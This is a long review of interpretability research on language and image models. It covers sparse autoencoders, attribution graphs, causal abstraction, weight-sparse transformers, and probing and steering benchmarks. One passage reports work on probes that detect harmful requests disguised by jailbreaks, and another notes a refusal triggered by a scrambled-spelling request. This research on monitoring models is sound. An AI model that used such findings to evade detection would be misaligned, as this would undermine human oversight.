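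SAEs can pass this test when features combine by addition. In artificial data made from known directions, the latents for a pair of features mostly matched the combined latents for each feature alone, with overlap scores of about 0.8 to 1 once the SAE was wide enough. In the real models, feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause of the losses, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar trends. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information before it disappeared.

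Some of the loss may also be correct, because a latent that tracks whether a noun comes directly after "a", as in "This is a shovel", should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The count also treats weakly and strongly active latents the same. The experiment shows that the set of active latents is a poor guide to how much a phrase's meaning has changed, but it doesn't establish that the direction for "shovel" has changed.

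Bolik and colleagues also compared active latents with human judgments about categories, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between the latents for a category and those for its members barely correlated with these judgments. Using this overlap to sort words into categories also worked slightly worse than comparing activation vectors directly. A network's features could be real and still fail this test, because a network need not group things as people do.

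### One concept in pictures and in words

Moving from text to images is a larger change of context. Some models turn pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to its caption. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on the picture vectors and another on the caption vectors of four such models. They paired latents that tended to be active on matching pictures and captions, and compared their directions.

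The directions were related but not the same. The picture and caption latents for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees, and those for policeman had a similarity of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Even the latents whose activity matched most closely usually pointed in somewhat different directions. Part of the difference could come from the method, since SAEs trained separately often learn different directions even from the same activations. Comparing two SAEs trained only on pictures would show how large this part is.

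A practical test still supports the conclusion. Lee and colleagues compared a single SAE for both pictures and captions with two separate SAEs, one for pictures and one for captions, each with half as many latents. After training, they matched the latents of the two separate SAEs. The separate SAEs rebuilt the vectors about as well as the single SAE (an error of 0.089, compared with 0.090), as we would expect if the single SAE was already using different latents for pictures and captions. When the researchers used the latents to find a caption for a picture, the matched SAEs ranked a correct one first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the single SAE.

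Lee and colleagues also prove that if a picture and its caption have different vectors, at least one concept must have a different direction in each. But their proof assumes that each vector contains only the features that the picture and caption share. If every picture vector also contained the same offset, the vectors would differ even if every concept had the same direction in pictures and captions.

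The four models also use separate networks to process pictures and text, which makes them more likely to represent the same concept with a different direction in each. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both pictures and text, so the result may not apply to models that process the two together.

### A test on image models

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether the directions that SAEs find in image models correspond to concepts people recognise. They trained three SAE designs on three image models and three sets of pictures, for 27 combinations. They cut each picture into 16 squares and had one program describe each square. They then labelled and scored latents using the standard procedure for text, with these descriptions in place of passages.

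| SAE design | Latents active at once | Variation explained | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.35 |

All 27 SAEs rebuilt the activations well, but none had an average label score above 0.44. The label score also didn't correlate strongly with any other quality measure the researchers tried. They conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that an SAE is interpretable.

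This tests the measures more than the hypothesis. Activations could be sums of directions even if people have no words for those directions. The descriptions of the squares also lose visual detail, which Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the low scores. An SAE with half its latents active at once is also not very sparse. For each image model, the overlap between the standard SAE's directions was identical to four decimal places on all three sets of pictures, which suggests that training barely moved the directions from their random starting points. The design that used the fewest latents at once had the highest average label score, which gives mild support to the idea of sparse features.

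### Richer shapes or local descriptions?

One response to these results, from Engels and colleagues, is to keep the idea of a feature but allow more shapes. They replace each direction in the formula with a small set of directions, so that activations become sums of points, circles and other shapes. Curves like the one for counting characters would also fit this approach.

A more radical response is that a feature describes a network only within a limited range of contexts, much as a flat map works for a city but not for the whole Earth. On this view, "shovel" might have one direction in short sentences about tools and another in a story, with no general rule connecting them. This would be consistent with Hasson and colleagues' idea of direct fit, which doesn't require features that apply in every context.

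It is hard to choose between these responses by fitting shapes to activations, because a sufficiently complicated shape can fit anything. The better test is prediction. Researchers could learn a feature's shape in some contexts, fix it, and then predict both the activations in new contexts and the effects of editing them. For adjectives, simple addition predicts that

h(yellow shovel) ≈ h(shovel) + h(yellow car) − h(car)

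where each h is the activation vector at the noun. If this fails, the vectors might still follow a more complicated rule that researchers could learn from some pairs of words and use to predict others. That would favour richer features. But if every pair needed its own correction, 100 adjectives and 100 nouns would need 10,000 of them, and "yellow" would be little more than a name for a collection of separate cases.

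The weekdays come closest to passing this test, because their arrangement hardly changed across thousands of excerpts. But they are an unusually regular set of words, and the excerpts were all short pieces of web text. The results for nouns don't settle the question, because Bolik and colleagues recorded which latents were active and did not try to predict one phrase's vector from another's. The results for pictures and captions fit either view. Two directions for baseball, one for pictures and one for text, would be a small addition to the linear hypothesis. The local view would be more convincing if photographs, drawings, cartoons, captions and news reports each needed their own direction.

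## Can features be assembled into an account of how the network computes?

A dictionary of features with stable meanings is still only a list of parts. The third reductionist commitment is that putting the parts back together explains the network's behaviour, which requires knowing how the features affect one another. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced these effects in a commercial language model, and a team at OpenAI trained small language models that are easier to trace. That year, two other groups examined how many different accounts can fit the same network.

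### Sparse substitutes for layers

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't explain how the latents active there produce those active a few layers later. In a language model, attention heads and layers of ordinary units lie in between. The units are a problem because they are nonlinear, so the effect of one latent depends on which others are active.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem with transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, but a transcoder receives the input to a layer of units and learns to predict the layer's output. Researchers can put it in the layer's place and, because it uses few latents at a time, follow the computation from latent to latent. In the team's cross-layer version, each latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later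 ones. The team built the 10-million-latent tool mentioned earlier for a small research model, and a 30-million-latent version for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the researchers replaced every layer of units in the research model with these substitutes, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The test was hard because it was limited to prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

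### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the latents active on one prompt influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head draws from each token. Hold these attention patterns fixed from now on, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
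2. Replace the layers of units with the transcoder. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the substitute matches the original exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate the direct influence of each active latent on each later one. This is a × w, where a is the earlier latent's activation and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes between the two.
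4. Prune the graph by discarding the latents and connections that contribute least to the output.
5. Group latents that play the same role, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers do this by hand.
6. Change a group's activations in the original model, and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The influences in the third step can be added together because the first two steps have fixed or replaced everything nonlinear between one latent and the next. If a "Texas" latent has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "Austin" latent's input. If two other latents contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 3.

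Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes (the latents, error terms, input tokens and outputs in the graph) and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

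The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut that operated alongside it. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas promoted latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" promoted latents for naming a capital. The latents for Texas and for naming a capital together promoted "Austin".

The researchers then intervened in the model itself. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital. The researchers also inhibited the Texas latents and activated California latents, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must rely partly on the Texas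 step.

Some successful interventions are more informative than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer has to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not guarantee.

The method can also produce results that contradict researchers' expectations. The researchers studied a rhyming couplet in which the first line ends in "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, and an experiment designed to test that would have focused on the wrong point in the text. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers could change the final word by suppressing these latents and activating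 one for "green", but only if they did so at the line break. They found such planning latents in about half of the poems they examined.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can check the labels exactly for arithmetic, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of latents combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Other groups estimate the size of the answer, and together the groups pick out 95. This account broadly agrees with the collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described, and adds the connections between those heuristics.

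Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs an intermediate step. A latent adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one latent were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for those two pairs would add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute. The latent would therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose answers are 4 and 6, so no latent can detect "the answer is 5" directly from the two numbers. For the same reason, a simple neuron can't detect that exactly one of a light and a tone is on. The model instead uses latents that each cover a small set of pairs, and later latents combine these.

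The interventions confirmed this structure. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

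### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers think even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples are good evidence that some behaviours of a large model have traceable steps, but poor evidence of how common such behaviours are.

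Some of the missing detail is in the error terms, which influence later parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained. The largest transcoders had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. The unexplained share grows with each step. If latents supply 80% of the input at each step, they account for only 64% after two. In one representative graph for the research model, latents and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt.

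The graphs explain less when prompts are unusual. Someone asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for a program that searches a computer for passwords, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly want an explanation in cases like this.

The method also doesn't explain attention patterns, which it takes as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that an attention head drew on that word because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" the first time. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. *Tracing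 Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

A more basic concern is that the substitute may get the right result in a different way from the model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. The influence of one latent on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent from the model. The graph is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, especially about neighbouring steps, but each one still needs to be tested.

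The choice of substitute also affects the account. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

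Other groups can now check such results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of publicly available models, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Arora and colleagues took a different approach to studying how a model chooses between "is" and "are", using the model's own neurons, which leaves no error term. But neurons are harder to label. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder latents were substantially more interpretable than neurons.

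### When does an algorithm describe a network?

With attribution graphs, researchers start from the network and build up a description of it. They can also start with an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. The standard test is causal abstraction, in which an algorithm counts as an account of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network.

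Consider a network that receives four shapes. It should answer yes if the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm calculates L, whether the first two shapes match, and R, whether the last two match, and answers yes if L and R are equal. The test works as follows:

1. Give the algorithm a circle, a circle, a star and a square. L is true and R is false, so the answer is no.
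2. Take the value of L from a second input that starts with a circle and a star, where L is false.
3. Put this value into the first calculation. L and R are now both false, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by replacing the activations that supposedly hold L with those from its run on the second input. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should also change to yes.

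The score is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This test is demanding because it checks both whether the intermediate values are present and how they combine.

In a distributed code, L is spread across many units. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activation vector, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the map to get a new activation vector. In most studies the map is linear, much like a rotation of the axes, which assumes that each variable has its own set of directions.

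### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove, under fairly mild conditions, that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The main conditions are that each layer gives different inputs different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation vector that produces it. The inputs must also be countable, as sentences are, and the network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

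The result holds because, if every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that vector and calculate L itself. After the swap, the reverse map can select an activation vector that makes the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researchers then credit the network with a computation that the map performed.

Experiments showed that this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that mention two people and then describe one giving something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. Their candidate algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, it perfectly fitted language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. On the problem with two pairs, a nonlinear map scored over 80% on a small untrained network.

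Linear maps were much more discriminating. For the largest language model, with 410 million parameters, their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But a linear map can be too restrictive. It can pick out the plane containing the circle of weekdays, but cannot separate items that a recurrent network stores at different scales along a single line. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test more discriminating, but only by assuming part of what researchers want to find out.

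Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. This suggests that the map had learned facts about the names instead of a general variable. But maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so the test cases have to differ from the training cases in a relevant way. Researchers can also penalise complicated maps or compare the score with that of an untrained network, as they do with probes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

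These results do not make attribution graphs meaningless. The Anthropic team trained its transcoders on general text before choosing the prompts, and the effects of latents combine by addition. These restrictions leave far less room to fit a favoured algorithm than an unrestricted map does. But two restricted methods can still give different accounts, as the Copenhagen example shows.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

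Several accounts can pass even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", the same function as the neuron that fires when either a light or a tone is on, but not both. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

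Researchers found 85 circuits that each gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled the units of each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also produced more than one account. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed the swapping test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

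One unit can have two labels. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. If we treat any activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes OR. If we set the cut-off at 1.5, it computes AND. The label "the sum of the inputs" covers both, so some of the disagreement comes from requiring every label to be a logic gate.

The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 labelled circuits with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because less of the network was spare. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would dominate. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained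 3,209 circuits that worked.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest account is enough, since a difference of one unit is a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another. They suggest stricter criteria, including a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. These criteria would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. A circuit that gives the right answer by itself may be a spare that hardly matters in the intact network, so researchers should also check that removing it worsens the network's performance. But this check can wrongly reject a circuit that matters but has a backup, like the neurons that favour a vowel after "an".

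Testing new inputs can also separate accounts that agree on the old ones. Exclusive or offers little chance to do this because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, while a language task has unlimited new inputs. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic answer: accepting several accounts as long as they predict and control the behaviour well. That may be enough for an engineer, but accepting them means no longer claiming to have found the one algorithm the network uses.

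### Networks trained to come apart

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. An SAE, by contrast, limits how many latents are active at once but leaves the model's dense connections in place. Each neuron in the weight-sparse models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

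The team trained models with a design similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also mildly limited activations, so that about one in four could be nonzero.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation over the training text. Each circuit consists of the model's own units and channels, without a transcoder or alignment map, so the account has no error from an imperfect substitute.

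### The quotation-mark circuit

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It depends on an attention head, which copies information, called values, from earlier tokens. Each earlier token also has a key, and the head gives most attention to tokens whose keys match the current token's query.

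The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer of units, one unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the text, the query is a positive constant, so the head draws on the opening mark and largely ignores the words in between.
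4. The head copies the positive or negative value to the current position, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head can put nearly all its attention on one token even when there are many others. Suppose the match between query and key is 8 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 50 other tokens. Attention is proportional to e raised to the match, so the opening mark gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 50), or about 98%. The account of this circuit includes how the head's attention is determined, which Anthropic's original graphs left out. Gao and colleagues say that the extension by Kamath and colleagues makes progress on this, but that superposition across heads in ordinary models usually prevents it from finding attention circuits this simple.

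The circuit performs the task almost perfectly with everything else fixed. The team also ran the reverse test, deleting each of its circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance fell sharply. If the network had a complete backup elsewhere, the deletion would have done little harm. Passing both tests is therefore much better evidence than there was for the 85 exclusive-or circuits. The quotation-mark circuit is also fairly self-contained, since its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that the task needs.

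### An explanation that predicts mistakes

The researchers could use a circuit for counting brackets to predict something new. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end, while a simple list needs one. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold to determine whether the list is nested.

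An average is a poor way to count brackets because it depends on the length of the text. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

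The explanation is impressive because it predicted errors outside the original task. But the bracket circuit is less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified account leaves out other parts that have another 1,217 connections. The researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without starting from a specific task.

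### The price of a simpler network

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model that were about equally good at predicting code. At the same level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing its total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, since training could choose from more possible connections.

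This trend has not yet produced large interpretable models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better software could narrow the gap but not close it, because chips process solid blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

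The explanations have limits even in these small models. The team worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Circuits for more complicated tasks often had nodes with several roles. The circuits also do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires the explanation to hold when parts outside the circuit take any value they have on ordinary text, not just their average, and when activations with the same label are swapped.

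The tasks also make decomposition easier. Closing a quotation, like modular addition, follows an exact rule that the researchers knew in advance. Success on such tasks shows that some language models trained under the right constraint contain parts that people can isolate and recombine, but a model that learned to continue conversations without that constraint may not have similar parts. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, which is close to what Hasson and colleagues expect.

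### From sparse models back to dense ones

Sparse models would be more useful if they revealed how existing dense models work, and some indirect evidence suggests they could. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens well and the same tokens badly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights. The failure on long lists also carried over to dense models. But both observations concern outputs, which can match even when the methods differ, as they did in the Clock and Pizza networks.

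Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Training also pushed combinations of layers from the two models toward giving the same predictions as the dense model alone.

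The researchers tested the bridges by changing a single channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. When they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also had the expected effect, but it was weaker. Both tests used models with only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

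## Do features predict and control behaviour better than simpler methods?

Gao and colleagues worked out how a small model counts brackets, which let them predict a mistake they had not yet seen it make. Such a result is valuable because it doesn't depend on whether a feature's label sounds convincing. Researchers who have split a network into the parts it really uses should be able to do things that are hard for people who see only its inputs and outputs, such as recognising a dangerous request disguised in an unfamiliar way.

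But usefulness is imperfect evidence that an account is true. A false account can be useful, as when astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth predicted eclipses. A true account can also be no help with a particular task, since knowing how an engine works doesn't help predict when the next bus will arrive. Success is therefore the strongest evidence when simpler methods fail at the same task. This comparison is particularly important for SAEs because partly random dictionaries came close to trained ones on several standard tests.

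### Classifying texts with a few latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from a front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text.

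For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear classifier on those latents alone. They hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The five competing methods, which used the activations directly, were a standard linear probe, a probe on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and a small neural network.

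Anyone who tries enough SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose a method for each task by its score on one set of examples, then tested it on another. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

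The researchers then tested harder conditions in which they expected SAEs to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one answer's share to as little as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any setting.

They also tested eight tasks on unfamiliar kinds of text, where standard linear probes often did better than SAE probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The researchers scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, and it was not active on the French phrase. The coffee latent that Ronge and colleagues studied responded in several languages,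 but nobody could tell from the two English labels which latent would work in other languages.

An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But when they added a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier.

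### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a task with more obvious practical value. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chat model, even those that include a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round the model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question.

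They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with other jailbreaks and other harmless disguises. A standard linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new examples from the training collections and 0.999 on those from the other collections. Classifiers that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on new examples from the training collections but clearly worse on the others, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

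Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. The researchers trained one linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations and another on the real activations. The probe trained on reconstructions performed worse by 0.002 on familiar examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore look almost complete on the data used to check it but lack information that matters for other data.

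The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the researchers had used the SAEs to help prepare the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two sets without detecting harm. The researchers removed differences of this kind before training either type of probe.

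### Were these fair tests?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that even a perfect dictionary might have done worse than a linear probe on the activations. If harmful intent depends a little on each of 200 features, and an SAE has a latent for every one, a probe limited to 20 latents would ignore the other 180. The linear probe could use all 200, because a weighted sum of directions is itself a direction. On this view, the experiments tested whether harmful intent is a simple combination of a few features, which nobody had established, rather than whether the SAE had found the right features.

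Smith and colleagues accept much of this, and say they are no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But if harmful intent is spread over hundreds of latents, as the reply concedes it may be, a person who reads the active ones may not recognise it, and recognising such things was a main reason for wanting a dictionary.

A better objection is that the classifiers made hardly any use of what the latents mean. The latents were selected statistically, which would have worked the same way without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues did run a small test in which a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. Dropping the less relevant ones raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but this recovered little of what the probes had lost in moving to such text.

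Labels should matter more when nobody has examples that isolate the problem. For instance, if all the surgeons in a classifier's training data were men, it might learn to associate surgeons with men. Ordinary training can't separate the two without examples of female surgeons, but a person could delete the latents labelled as gender. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study, led by Samuel Marks, in which SAE latents helped remove a bias from a classifier. Even here, there should be a simpler alternative, such as deleting words like "he" and "she" from the text.

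### Steering 500 concepts

Steering is a harder test than detection because changing the latent must change the output in the way its label implies. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma models include a given concept in their answers. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of public SAEs, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

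A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so that any low score pulls the result down. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. This prevents a high result for text that mentions the concept in every line but ignores the question, which strong steering can easily produce. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

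They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the same concepts in text. The competing methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning of activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
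| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting here means telling the model in words to include the concept, and fine-tuning means training it further on suitable answers. Losing to these methods is weak evidence against SAE latents being real features, because the model's makers trained it to follow instructions. The loss to the difference between averages is more informative, because that method and SAEs both add one direction to the same layer, and the difference is very easy to compute. But its lead over SAEs in steering was small compared with the gap between either method and prompting.

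When Wu and colleagues chose latents using the examples instead of the labels, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often contained a suitable latent under another label. This is only modest evidence in their favour, since a classifier that just counted words did as well. Choosing latents this way also didn't improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but had the worst steering in the table, so the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for producing it.

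Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. The automatic labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The benchmark tested the dictionary and its labels together, so the dictionary might do better with different labels.

### What if people supply the labels?

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) tested this possibility in *Steering LLMs?*, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which are question-and-answer websites on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users tag their own posts, for example with "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a cut-off on that share predicted each tag.

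They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing each chosen latent at a high value. On several forums, the steering scores were about equal to the LoRA score from AxBench and far above what SAEs had achieved on AxBench, but prompting still did better.

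Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier benchmark, which used different concepts, so the match with LoRA isn't a like-for-like comparison. Prompting scored higher with their tags than with the old labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to write about than many automatic labels. LoRA might have scored higher too if they had run it on the tags.

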